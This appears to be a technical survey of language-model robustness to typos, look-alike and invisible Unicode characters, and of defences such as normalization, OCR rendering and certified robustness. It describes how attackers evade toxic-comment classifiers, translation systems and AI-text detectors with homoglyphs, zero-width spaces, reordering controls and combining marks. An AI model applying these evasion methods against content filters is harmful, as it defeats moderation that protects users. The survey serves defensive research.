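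The model then applies one layer of attention within blocks of 128 characters and merges every four positions into one. This reduces 2,048 characters to 512 positions, which go through the twelve layers that do most of the computation. For tasks that need an answer for each character, further layers expand the result back to full length.

Merging positions makes character models much faster. A multilingual BERT processed 9,000 training examples a second with subword tokens but 925 with plain characters, and its score at finding the passage that answers a question fell from 63.2 to 59.5. CANINE, which merges positions, processed 6,400 examples a second and scored 66.0.

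A version of CANINE trained to predict characters was worse than the subword model at finding names in news text, scoring 74.0 on a standard test compared with 87.8. It tended to miss rare names such as "JCPenney", which the subword model seemed to have memorized. Adding vectors for short sequences of characters raised its score to 86.7, so some of what a subword vocabulary stores is worth keeping.

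### Raw bytes

Xue and colleagues made the simplest change, adapting mT5, a multilingual model that reads subword tokens, to read bytes instead. They called the result ByT5. At the size they used for their typo tests, 42% of mT5's 1.23 billion parameters store token vectors or help to choose output tokens. ByT5 needs hardly any parameters for this, so they used the rest to make its other layers wider. Three-quarters of ByT5's layers process the input, because they have to learn which byte sequences form words.

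They corrupted the text in five ways, most of which also appear in later studies. The task was to decide whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is unrelated to another. After training on English examples alone, mT5 answered 81.1% correctly on clean text in many languages, and ByT5 79.7%. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost on the corrupted text.

| Corruption | mT5, clean training | ByT5, clean training | mT5, corrupted training | ByT5, corrupted training |
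|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each character has a 10% chance of disappearing | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Each character has a 20% chance of one to three repeats | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Capitals with a space around each letter | 34.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 8.7 |
| All capitals | 8.1 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Random capitals | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 |

ByT5 lost less in every case. Of these corruptions, dropped characters are the most like ordinary typos, but a 10% rate is severe because a five-letter word has a 41% chance of losing at least one letter. Without training on text with dropped characters, ByT5 had 68.3% accuracy on it and mT5 had 62.8%. Some of ByT5's lead may come from its larger layers, which do about 20% more computation on a sequence of the same length, but it was pre-trained on only about a quarter as much text.

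*MANTa* (2022), which introduces a model that learns how to group bytes, found a different pattern. Its experiment deleted, replaced or inserted bytes at 5%, 10% or 15% of positions. Without training on such errors, the new model handled them about as well as ByT5 and the subword model T5. After training on them, both byte-based models adapted, while T5 still got much worse as the errors increased. Reading bytes may therefore make it easier for a model to learn from corrupted text without always making it very tolerant of such text beforehand.

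ByT5 took about 33% longer to pre-train than mT5. In use, it was 6.4 to 9.5 times slower at comparing sentences and 3.7 to 6.4 times slower at summarizing documents. On single words, it ranged from almost as fast to 2.6 times slower. Xue and colleagues consider this acceptable where speed matters little, but many spam filters and chat systems need to respond quickly.

### Patches of varying length

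CANINE's groups of four have a drawback for misspelled text: one extra letter shifts the boundaries of every later group. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024), from researchers at Meta, instead starts a new group, or patch, where the text becomes hard to predict. A small byte-level language model estimates the probability *p(v)* of each possible next byte *v*, given the bytes before it. The uncertainty about the next byte is its entropy:

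*H* = − Σ *p(v)* log *p(v)*

In the simplest version, a new patch begins wherever *H* exceeds a set threshold. If a text asks who composed *The Magic Flute*, the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but "ozart" is easy to predict after "M" and can share a patch. A light encoder turns each patch into one vector, a large transformer processes these vectors, and a light decoder turns the results back into bytes. The large transformer takes fewer steps when patches are longer. With patches averaging eight bytes, the model needs nearly 50% less computation to run than a comparable subword model, although existing software is better optimized for subword models.

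The model combines each byte's vector with vectors for the sequences of three to eight bytes that end there. A wrong letter therefore still changes the vectors of the next seven bytes as well as its own. It can also move patch boundaries, since the letters after a typo are probably harder to predict.

H-Net, the model in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns its boundaries together with its main task. For each byte, it computes a vector *a*, and for the byte before it a vector *b*. The probability of a boundary between them is

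½ (1 − cos(*a*, *b*))

which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. H-Net often put boundaries between words even after someone had removed the spaces, which CharacterBERT cannot do.

Both studies tested their models on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage, and used the same five kinds of corruption. None of the models had special training on corrupted text. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three models have 8 billion parameters, and the last two have 1.3 and 1.6 billion.

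| Corruption | Llama 3 (subword) | Byte Latent Transformer | Llama 3.1 (subword, 16 times the data) | Subword transformer | H-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 10% of characters dropped | 53.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Characters repeated | 57.0 | 66.6 | 61.5 | 28.5 | 33.0 |
| Capitals with spaces | 45.6 | 57.9 | 61.3 | 31.6 | 31.1 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 76.5 | 43.0 | 61.7 |
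| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.0 | 28.0 | 44.1 |

The Byte Latent Transformer scored higher than Llama 3, trained on the same data, on every kind of corrupted text. Its lead was 1.5 points on clean text, 4.4 with dropped characters and 9.6 with repeated ones. But Llama 3.1, an ordinary subword model with 16 times the training data, came within a point of it on dropped characters. Averaged over the five corruptions, Llama 3.1 scored 64.3 and the byte model 65.1 (the paper lists 64.3 for the byte model, which doesn't match its separate scores). A developer can therefore get most of the same tolerance by training on more data, but this costs much more.

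H-Net's advantage over the subword model was mostly on text with altered capitalization. It led by 16.1 points on random capitals and 18.7 on all capitals, but by only 4.0 on dropped characters, slightly less than its 4.2-point lead on clean text. Guessing would score 25%, so the gap between the models shrinks as both approach that score. Measured by points above guessing, H-Net was modestly more robust to dropped characters, keeping 26% of its clean-text margin while the subword model kept 17%.

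More data did not improve knowledge of spelling in the same way. On a benchmark of tasks such as spelling words and swapping letters, the Byte Latent Transformer scored 54.1, Llama 3 scored 27.5 and Llama 3.1 scored 20.0. Llama 3.1 coped with misspelled text about as well as the byte model despite its much lower score on this benchmark, so a good score on such tasks is weak evidence that a model will tolerate typos.

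### Smaller units or more consistent ones

Comparisons between byte and subword models usually mix the effect of the input units with differences in size, structure or data. Altıntaş and colleagues reduced this problem by training fourteen models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. One read bytes. They measured the relative drop in accuracy,

(clean accuracy − accuracy on altered text) / clean accuracy

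on simple questions that native speakers had rewritten with realistic errors.

On English text with spelling and grammar mistakes, the byte model's accuracy fell by 4%, the smallest drop of the fourteen models; the average was 11%. On a separate set of English questions with typos, scanning errors, altered spacing and homoglyphs, it fell by 14%, close to the average of 15%. The questions come from only 40 originals, so small differences are weak evidence.

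The most robust model overall read subword tokens. Its tokenizer, TokenMonster, has only 32,000 tokens, learned from English text. Yet the model's accuracy fell by an average of 17% across all languages and kinds of change, compared with 22% for the byte model. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that consistency is the reason. Many tokenizers have different tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it, while TokenMonster treats the two alike. It also limits how many token sequences can represent the same word. The model was less accurate than others on clean text, so this consistency may reduce accuracy when there are no typos.

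Smaller units do seem to help in some other languages. *KOMBO* (2026) tests Korean models with up to 40% random typos. Performance fell more gradually for models that read whole characters, or the individual letters that make up each character, than for models that read larger units.

### Teaching spelling to existing models

Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) observed in *Bolmo* that all leading language models still used subword tokens. Because training a large byte model from scratch is expensive, they converted an existing subword model, Olmo 3. First they froze its main layers and trained a small encoder, decoder and boundary predictor around them, so that the whole system reproduced the original model's behavior from bytes. Then they trained everything together on 39.3 billion tokens of text. The whole conversion took less than 1% of a typical pre-training budget.

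The converted model came close to Olmo 3 on standard tests and did much better on questions about characters. It still uses part of the old vocabulary, because each byte's vector includes the vector of the longest subword token that ends at that byte. These subword vectors give good performance for little computation, but a typo can change which token matches. Minixhofer and colleagues could have achieved about the same performance without them by using a larger encoder.

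*Byte Latent Transformer* reports an earlier conversion, which started from the main layers of Llama 3.1. The converted model scored 63.7 on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 66.3 for Llama 3.1 and 25.2 for a byte model trained from scratch on the same amount of data. It trailed Llama 3.1 by more on some other tasks, including by 4.6 points on HellaSwag.

A smaller change is to keep the tokenizer but build each token's vector from its bytes and their positions, so that tokens with similar spelling start with similar vectors. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) tests this on a 124-million-parameter model, using 110 pairs of prompts that differ only by a typo in an important word. The model's most likely next token stayed the same more often than with ordinary vectors. The typos were all substitutions and swaps, which leave most letters in place. Deletions and insertions might be harder to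 handle because they shift every later letter. The method also doesn't change how the tokenizer splits misspelled words.

Developers can also train a subword model on randomly chosen ways of splitting the same text. Common words then sometimes appear in fragments, which trains the model to combine them. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest this as a possible compromise between the efficiency of subword tokens and the robustness of bytes.

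### When an attacker chooses the typo

The typo tests above all used random or preset changes. Pruthi and colleagues instead tested four film-review classifiers against an attacker who tries every permitted edit, and character models did badly. Three of the classifiers used the same kind of recurrent network but read words, characters or both. The fourth was BERT, which reads word pieces. All figures are accuracy in percent.

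| Input | No edit | One swap | One deletion | One key slip | One insertion | Any one edit | Any two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| Words and characters | 80.5 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| Characters | 70.3 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 33.8 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| Word pieces | 90.3 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 46.2 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

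A single character edit lowered the word model's accuracy by 20.6 points and the character model's by 37.7. Most typos of a word become the same input to the word model, but each one becomes a new input to the character model. If these extra options help the attacker, edits with more possible variants should do more damage to the character model. The results fit this explanation. There are many more ways to insert a letter than to swap two neighboring ones, and insertions lowered the character model's accuracy by 19.8 points more than swaps did, compared with 4.3 points for the word model.

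A model can be better on random typos and worse against an attacker. Suppose a sentence has ten words, each with ten possible typos. A word model treats all typos of a word alike, so it receives only ten different altered inputs. If it has a 4% chance of failing on each, it will handle a random typo 96% of the time and every possible typo 0.96<sup>10</sup>, or 66%, of the time. A character model receives 100 different inputs. If it has a 1% chance of failing on each, it will handle a random typo 99% of the time but every possible typo only 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%, of the time. In practice the character model's failures would cluster, so the last figure would be higher.

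Reducing the attacker's options also helped the character model. Pruthi and colleagues put their typo corrector in front of it and replaced unknown words with "a", which raised accuracy against a single edit from 32.6% to 55.2% without reducing accuracy on clean text.

These figures may not carry over to newer models. The character classifier learned its character representations from a few thousand reviews, while ByT5 and its successors were pre-trained on very large collections of web text, which contain many misspellings. This pre-training may have made some byte models less sensitive to any single typo, so that having more typos to choose from helps an attacker less.

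Byte models also make some attacks easier to compute. When one English letter replaces another, one byte changes and the sequence stays the same length. An attacker can then use the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible replacement at once, which is much harder when a typo turns one token into four. A defender can use the same estimates for adversarial training. Insertions and deletions still shift the later bytes, and patch boundaries can move, so the estimates are only a guide to which edits to try.

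The noise experiments on ByT5, the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net don't measure how these models would do under an attack that searches for the most harmful edits. The H-Net study calls its altered text adversarial, but the alterations followed fixed recipes and did not depend on the model's answers. A fair test would run the search separately for each model and compare byte and subword models trained on the same data. The fourteen models from Altıntaş and colleagues would suit this test well because they are public and differ only in their tokenizers.

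## Look-alike and invisible characters

Reading characters or bytes does not by itself protect a model when an attacker swaps a letter for a look-alike, because the two letters have different codes. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) replaced the Latin "a" in "paypal" with its Cyrillic look-alike, and Google Translate's Russian output changed from "PayPal" to "папа", which means "father".

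Look-alikes are easier to repair than ordinary typos in that a fixed table can turn a Cyrillic "а" back into a Latin one without any knowledge of English, whereas a corrector has to determine which word "acress" stands for. But the table is never complete, and some languages require the characters it removes.

### One appearance, several encodings

Unicode gives every character a number, called a code point, and a font supplies the shape that appears on the screen. Nothing prevents two code points from having the same shape, or one from having no shape at all. Besides homoglyphs and invisible characters, Boucher and colleagues study attacks with two kinds of control characters:

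- **Reordering characters** exist so that Hebrew or Arabic can appear in the same line as English. They can also make stored text appear in a different order. A sentence can show the account number 1234 while the stored digits run 4321, and a translation program then outputs 4321.
- **Deletion characters**, such as an encoded backspace, hide the character before them, which stays in the stored text.

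Deletion characters are the hardest to use in practice because copying text from a screen usually drops the hidden characters. Homoglyphs and invisible characters are more likely to remain when text is transferred. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that both survived delivery as phone messages and looked the same on Android and iOS.

Boucher and colleagues tested eight models, including commercial ones from Google and Microsoft, with an automated search that tried combinations of up to five such edits and kept the most harmful. Every model was vulnerable to at least some of the edits. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions lowered the performance of IBM's classifier for toxic comments by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on that classifier or on the models for recognizing names and emotions, most likely because the tokenizers of these models already discard them.

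### A normalization pipeline

Even without an attack, the same text can be encoded in Unicode in several ways. The letter "é" can be one character, or an "e" followed by a combining mark that adds the accent. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) explains the two kinds of equivalence that Unicode defines. Canonically equivalent characters should always look and behave the same, as the two versions of "é" do. Compatibility equivalents represent the same abstract character but may look different, like "5" and the superscript "⁵".

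Unicode normalization converts equivalent strings to a single form. The four standard forms are NFC, NFD, NFKC and NFKD. Those with a K also replace compatibility equivalents. Accented letters end up composed in the forms ending in C and decomposed in those ending in D.

| Form | "é" | The ligature "ﬁ" | "2⁵" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | one character | unchanged | unchanged |
| NFD | "e" and an accent | unchanged | unchanged |
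| NFKC | one character | "f" and "i" | "25" |
| NFKD | "e" and an accent | "f" and "i" | "25" |

A defense against look-alikes adds further steps. For example, an attacker might write "fine" as "ﬁ​ñе", using the ligature "ﬁ", a zero-width space, an "n" with a tilde, and a Cyrillic "е". The pipeline repairs these one at a time.

| Step | Characters after the step |
|---|---|
| Original | ﬁ, zero-width space, ñ, Cyrillic е |
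| Compatibility decomposition (NFKD) | f, i, zero-width space, n, combining tilde, Cyrillic е |
| Table of confusable characters | f, i, zero-width space, n, combining tilde, Latin e |
| Removal of combining marks | f, i, zero-width space, n, Latin e |
| Removal of format characters | f, i, n, e |

Format characters are a Unicode category that includes the zero-width space, the joiners used in emoji and the controls for text direction. Full pipelines usually also turn curly quotation marks into straight ones and reduce repeated spaces to one.

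Decomposition has to come before mark removal, because "ñ" is otherwise a single character with no separate mark to remove. It should also come before the look-alike table if the table is to stay small. Decomposition splits the Cyrillic "ё" into a Cyrillic "е" and two dots, so a table applied afterward needs an entry only for "е", while a table applied first also needs one for "ё". The pipeline in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies its table first.

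These steps do not undo reordering or deletion. Removing the direction controls from the account number leaves the digits in their stored order, 4321, although the reader saw 1234. A backspace is not a format character, so it stays in the text. Removing only the backspace would leave the letter it was hiding. Boucher and colleagues recommend applying Unicode's display rules to put the text in the order a reader sees, and carrying out each deletion, before passing the text to the model. A system can also warn about such characters, since ordinary input rarely contains a backspace.

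### Why the Cyrillic "а" needs a table

NFKD leaves the Cyrillic "е" in the example unchanged because it belongs to a different alphabet, and Unicode doesn't treat characters as equivalent just because they look alike. The resemblance can also disappear when the text changes case. A capital Cyrillic "Н" looks like a Latin "H", but it stands for an "n" sound and its lowercase form is "н". Merging such letters would corrupt ordinary Russian text.

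The Unicode Consortium publishes a database of confusable characters. According to *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* (Deng, Linsky and Wright, 2020), the database sorts similar-looking characters and strings into groups and names one member of each group as its prototype. Replacing every character with its prototype gives look-alike strings the same encoding. About 5,000 of the entries are single characters. Deng and colleagues could display 4,666 of them. These formed 1,313 groups, most with no more than ten members and the largest with 71.

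The database is incomplete, especially for Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Deng and colleagues trained a neural network on pictures of characters to find missing entries. It learned to give similar vectors to the same character in different fonts and dissimilar vectors to randomly paired characters, which seldom look alike. On pairs with known answers, it was right 91% of the time. Applied to the rest of Unicode, it predicted 8,452 look-alikes missing from the database.

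Nobody knows how many of these 8,452 predictions are correct. Deng and colleagues inspected a random sample and concluded only that some of them are probably correct. An attacker needs only one that works and can check candidates by eye. A defender who adds them all to a table also adds the wrong ones, and each wrong entry merges two characters that readers can tell apart.

Whether characters look alike also depends on the font. In many fonts, "rn" looks like "m" and a capital "I" looks like a lowercase "l". Scammers used the second pair in 2000 to imitate PayPal's web address. A table that merged every such pair would damage ordinary English words, so developers who normalize text for a language model tend to use a shorter table for the alphabet they expect.

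### What normalization damages

Di Cristofaro applied NFKC to 8,160 characters, comprising Latin letters and symbols shared by many languages, and this reduced them to 5,850 distinct characters. Many of the lost distinctions are decorative, but some carry meaning. For example, NFKC turns "2⁵" into "25" and the trademark emoji into the letters "TM".

Other emoji depend on an invisible character. A phone draws the face with spiral eyes from three code points: a face with crossed-out eyes, a zero-width joiner and a dizzy symbol. Removing format characters deletes the joiner and leaves two separate emoji. Di Cristofaro avoids this by replacing each emoji with its official name before normalizing the text.

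The damage to languages other than English is more serious:

- Removing combining marks turns the German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already), and the Japanese "が" (ga) into "か" (ka). In Hindi, some vowels are combining marks, so this step deletes them.
- Removing format characters deletes the zero-width non-joiner, which Persian spelling uses to keep certain neighboring letters from connecting.
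- A table from Cyrillic to Latin turns the Russian "сахар" (sugar) into "caxap", because all of its letters have Latin look-alikes.

A gentler rule would convert only words that mix two alphabets, which leaves "сахар" alone and still repairs a "paypal" with one Cyrillic letter. It fails when an attacker can write the whole word in one foreign alphabet. Deng and colleagues show a demonstration website whose Cyrillic address imitates Apple's in this way. A system can also normalize a copy of the text for a spam filter and leave the original unchanged, but that does not help when the filter itself has to classify Russian or Persian text.

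### Normalizing the input but not the training data

Developers can normalize text when they train a model, when they use it, or both. Mady and colleagues tested these choices separately on detectors of AI-written text. The detectors were versions of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained on up to 1.55 million human and AI texts. Some of the AI texts had been altered by attacks such as paraphrasing, substituting homoglyphs and inserting zero-width spaces.

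The test was RAID, a public benchmark with 672,000 texts whose labels the researchers could not see. The table shows the percentage of AI-written texts each detector caught at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts.

| Training text | Test text | All AI texts | Unaltered | Homoglyphs | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Raw | 79.48 | 95.28 | 11.05 | 1.12 |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.52 | 95.44 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
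| Raw | Raw | 93.78 | 97.17 | 85.78 | 73.80 |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.57 | 96.98 | 96.98 | 96.98 |

Normalizing the test text completely removed the effect of both attacks because it made each altered text identical to the original. The model trained on normalized text then caught 95.4% of texts with homoglyphs, up from 11.05%. (The paper's abstract gives 96.98%, but that figure is for the model trained on raw text.) Normalization hardly changed the effect of other kinds of attack.

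Normalization reverses the character changes, which helped when it was applied to the test text but did harm when it was applied to the training text. Altered copies became exact duplicates of the originals, and routine deduplication then removed them. In a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, this removed 35.4%, including every example with homoglyphs or zero-width spaces. A model trained without examples of these attacks failed badly on raw text.

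Training on raw text and normalizing the test text worked best, but it beat normalizing both by only 2.05 points. When Mady and colleagues trained one configuration three times with different random seeds, the results spanned 10.68 points, so the lead could be due to chance. A stronger reason to keep altered examples in the training data is that normalization can miss some characters. The model trained on raw text still caught 85.78% of texts with homoglyphs when its input wasn't normalized, so it would probably do better than the model trained on normalized text on a look-alike that the normalization table doesn't contain.

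Normalization also helped Fast-DetectGPT, a detector with no training for the task, which scores a text by how predictable it is to a language model. The chance that it ranked a random AI text above a random human one rose from 0.683 to 0.873 on texts with homoglyphs, and from 0.604 to 0.875 on texts with zero-width spaces. The common cause of the errors is that these characters break words into extra tokens. Homoglyphs multiplied the number of tokens by 3.4 for BERT and by 4.1 for DeBERTa, and normalization restores the usual tokens.

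Normalizing the input barely changed detectors' results on two other benchmarks, which contain no Unicode tricks. But all the tests were in English, and RAID's attacks are fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker would read the table and choose a look-alike missing from it.

### Rendering the text and reading it back

A more general way to remove hidden differences is to give the model only the text a reader would see. Boucher and colleagues proposed drawing the input as an image, then using optical character recognition (OCR) to convert it back into text for the main model. Zero-width characters don't appear in the image, reordered text comes out in the order displayed, and letters erased by control characters are gone. The defender doesn't need to list look-alikes or retrain the main model.

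In a test on an English-to-French translation model, with 500 sentences for each kind of attack, OCR stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. The homoglyphs in the remaining attacks looked slightly different from the letters they replaced, and the OCR program misread them more often than normal text. It also misread some unaltered sentences, which lowered the translation score on clean text by 6.2%.

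These results come from a non-adaptive test. Boucher and colleagues reused attacks they had prepared against the translation model alone and did not search for text that the OCR program would misread.

### Vectors based on shape

OCR turns the image back into ordinary characters and discards any uncertainty about what they were. Another approach gives the model information about each character's shape. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, drew each character as a 24-by-24-pixel image and used the brightness of its 576 pixels as the character's vector. A normal model starts with random vectors and learns them from usage, so the vectors of rare look-alikes reflect almost nothing about their appearance. With pixel vectors, "e" and "ė" have similar vectors from the start.

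The VIPER attack replaces each character, with probability *p*, by one that resembles it. The easy version has only one replacement for each letter, the same letter with an accent. The harder version chooses among up to 20 characters whose Unicode descriptions name the same letter, including superscripts and some forms that look quite different.

Six volunteers restored at least 93% of the characters correctly even when *p* was 0.8. They restored 75% of sentences perfectly when the replacements were easy. They also made mistakes when copying unaltered sentences, and got 72.5% of those perfectly right.

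The models did much worse, and their performance hardly differed between easy and hard replacements. When *p* was 0.4, three programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on fell below 60% of their normal accuracy. At that rate, 92% of five-letter words contain at least one replacement. A program that converts spelling into pronunciation lost 40% of its performance when *p* was only 0.1.

Eger and colleagues compared four defenses:

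- training on text altered by VIPER
- pixel vectors
- both together
- a rule that replaces each unusual character with the standard one whose image is closest

The rule is in effect an automatic table of confusable characters. It restored performance almost to normal against the easy accents, with a small loss on clean text. Against the harder replacements, combining altered training text with pixel vectors did better on every task except detecting toxic comments.

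With half of the characters replaced, pixel vectors alone slightly lowered accuracy at labeling words, training on altered text alone raised it by about 12 percentage points, and the two together raised it by about 20. Apparently, a model trained only on clean text can fail to use the similarity between "e" and "ė", because nothing in its training requires it. Even with both defenses, a program that groups words into phrases stayed below 60% of its normal score when 90% of characters were replaced.

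Comparing images pixel by pixel is also a crude way to measure resemblance. Eger and colleagues note that it gives "s" and the small raised "ˢ" a low similarity score because their pixels don't overlap. *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* (2020) makes the same objection and adds that many of the nearest neighbors of "Q" don't look like a "Q".

VIPER chooses its replacements at random, so these results measure average damage. With *p* at 0.1, it lowered the predicted toxicity of 24.1% of toxic comments. In 55% of those cases, it had happened to alter a word on the researchers' list of 20 offensive words. An attacker who targeted such words would probably succeed more often.

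### Models that read rendered text

A model can also learn language from images of whole sentences, which removes the need for a tokenizer or a separate OCR program. Rust, Lotz and colleagues built PIXEL this way in 2022. They drew text as a long strip, cut it into small square patches, hid some and trained the model to fill in the missing pixels. This resembles the training of BERT, which fills in missing words. PIXEL did somewhat worse than BERT on ordinary English but was more robust when look-alike characters replaced letters. It can also process any script that a font can draw.

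Reading text as images creates practical problems. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) point out that the font, letter size and image width become part of the model. Long text has to be divided among several images, and a cut in the wrong place can split a word or a letter. The program that draws the text must also handle invisible characters and text direction correctly, or the original attacks will work again.

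### Attacks that survive rendering

The same researchers then looked for changes that remain in the image. Combining marks suit this purpose because an attacker can place one on any letter, including letters that never carry an accent in any language. The marks are visible, so the attack relies on people ignoring a few stray dots and strokes.

Boucher and colleagues searched for the most harmful placement of up to five marks per sentence, this time running the search on the complete defended system. They needed access only to its outputs, not its weights. The table compares performance with no marks and with five.

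| System | Measure | No marks | Five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR, an OCR model from Microsoft | Levenshtein distance from the input | 0 | 12 |
| TrOCR in front of a translation model | Translation score | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| TrOCR in front of IBM's toxic-comment classifier | Accuracy (%) | 87.6 | 31.8 |
| Translation model that reads images | Translation score | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| CANINE, answering questions | Score | 67.6 | 5.0 |

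If the OCR model only copied the five marks or misread the letters beneath them, the recognized text should change by about five characters at most. The actual distance was 12, so the marks also disrupted the model's reading of other letters. Two marks were enough to push the defended toxic-comment classifier below 50% accuracy. CANINE, which reads characters rather than images, lost the most, so learning from individual characters gave it little protection against unfamiliar accents.

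The researchers surveyed 194 people online to check that they could still read the altered sentences. Between 93.3% and 97.9% retyped the sample sentences correctly. Participants also judged whether each of 12 sentences was toxic, and between 80.4% and 99.5% answered correctly, including on six sentences that the defended classifier got wrong. The survey included no unaltered sentences for comparison, so it can't rule out a small effect on readers.

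The proposed remedy removes combining marks before drawing the text, as the normalization pipeline does. This stops the tested attack, but the supplied search pattern covers only the main block, which contains 112 of Unicode's 256 combining marks. It also misses letters such as "é" when they are stored as a single character. Decomposing the text first, then removing every combining mark, would fix both problems. An image-reading system for English therefore still needs part of the normalization pipeline it was supposed to replace.

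For languages that depend on accents, Boucher and colleagues suggest adversarially training the OCR program or image-reading model. They warn that too much of this training may teach a model to ignore every mark, so that it still recognizes letters that people can no longer read.

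## Proving that a few edits cannot change the answer

The combining-mark attack succeeded because the systems' developers had not prepared for those characters. A certificate is a proof that no permitted edit changes a model's answer on a particular text, so it rules out unforeseen attacks within a stated limit. The certified radius is the largest edit distance for which the proof succeeds. If a spam filter has a certified radius of three character edits on an email, no combination of three or fewer edits can change how it classifies that email.

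The verdict may still be wrong, so certified accuracy at a given distance leaves out misclassified texts.

Unless a robust encoding gives variants the same code, most models treat each variant as a new input, so a proof has to cover huge numbers of variants without running the model on each.

### Carrying intervals through the network

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, produced the first such proofs for neural networks that classify text. Their attacker can replace a few characters with neighbors on the keyboard, or a few words with synonyms. The proof for a sentence takes four steps:

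1. List every sentence that is one permitted substitution away.
2. Run each of these through the network's first layer, and record the lowest and highest value that each number in the layer takes.
3. Use these intervals to calculate intervals for the next layer, and continue to the output. If *u* lies between 1 and 2 and *v* lies between 0 and 3, for example, then *u* − *v* lies between −2 and 2.
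4. Compare the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class still wins, no permitted substitution can change the answer.

The list of single typos is enough to cover several typos at once. Suppose three typos would separately shift the sentence's vectors by *a*, *b* and *c*. Together they shift them by *a* + *b* + *c*, which is the average of 3*a*, 3*b* and 3*c*. The main calculation in the first layer is linear, so its result for that average lies between its lowest and highest results for 3*a*, 3*b* and 3*c*. Huang and colleagues therefore triple the shift from each single typo and record the lowest and highest results, which also bound the result for every combination of three.

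The intervals are always wide enough to be safe, but they can become much wider than necessary. Take a toy network that holds two numbers, *u* and *v*, and replaces them at every layer with *u* + *v* and *u* − *v*. Suppose typos can move each number anywhere between −1 and 1. After one layer, both numbers lie between −2 and 2, and the intervals are exact. After two layers, the first number is (*u* + *v*) + (*u* − *v*) = 2*u*, which still lies between −2 and 2. But interval arithmetic ignores the connection between the two sums. It allows both to equal 2 at the same time, which would require *u* to be 2, and it returns the interval from −4 to 4. The gap grows with depth:

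| Layers | True range of the first number | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| 2 | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 |
| 4 | −4 to 4 | −16 to 16 |
| 6 | −8 to 8 | −64 to 64 |

If the network keeps its answer whenever the first number is above −3, the two-layer version is safe, but the calculation can't prove it.

For ordinary networks, the intervals were usually too wide to prove anything. Huang and colleagues solved this by training networks to have narrow intervals. Their training loss combines the usual loss with the loss on the worst scores the intervals allow. The weight on this worst-case loss rises from zero to three-quarters during training.

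They compared this with other kinds of training on small character-level networks, allowing three key slips in a film review or two in a news article. The HotFlip attack uses the model's gradient to choose which characters to replace. The last column for each task comes from trying every permitted variant, so it gives exact robust accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Reviews, clean | Reviews, HotFlip | Reviews, robust | News, clean | News, HotFlip | News, robust |
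|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| Random typos | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 | 88.4 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| Narrow intervals | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

On film reviews, robust accuracy was 47 points lower with adversarial training than with training for narrow intervals, although adversarial training looked slightly better when tested with the HotFlip attack. One of the edits HotFlip missed changed "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times", which turned a negative verdict into a positive one.

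Trying every variant took up to 1,436,026 passes through the network for a single review. The interval method certified a comparable share of reviews with at most 206 passes through the first layer and two through the rest of the network.

The networks had only a few layers, and Huang and colleagues expected the intervals to widen in deeper networks. The method also applies only to edits that keep the text the same length, so it doesn't cover missing or extra letters.

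### Voting over copies with random deletions

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so the network's depth is not a problem. The system makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) made the copies in *RS-Del* by deleting random parts of the input, and proved that the vote resists insertions, deletions and substitutions.

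The argument is easiest to follow for substitutions. Let *p* be the deletion rate, the chance that a copy loses any particular unit of the text, such as a word. Let *μ* be the share of copies of the original text that vote for the winning class. Suppose an attacker replaces *r* words:

1. A copy loses all *r* of the replaced words with probability *p*<sup>r</sup>.
2. When this happens, nothing the attacker wrote is left. The copy could equally well have come from the original text, so the vote is unaffected.
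3. The attacker can therefore influence at most a share 1 − *p*<sup>r</sup> of the votes.
4. Even if all of these votes switch, the winning class keeps a share of at least *μ* − (1 − *p*<sup>r</sup>).

With two classes, the answer stays the same as long as this share is at least one-half. Solving for *r* gives the certified radius, which is the whole part of

log(3/2 − *μ*) / log *p*

If *μ* is 0.95 and *p* is 0.9, this is log(0.55)/log(0.9) = 5.67, so the radius is five edits. After five substitutions, the winning class has at least 54.0% of the vote. After six, the guaranteed share falls to 48.1%.

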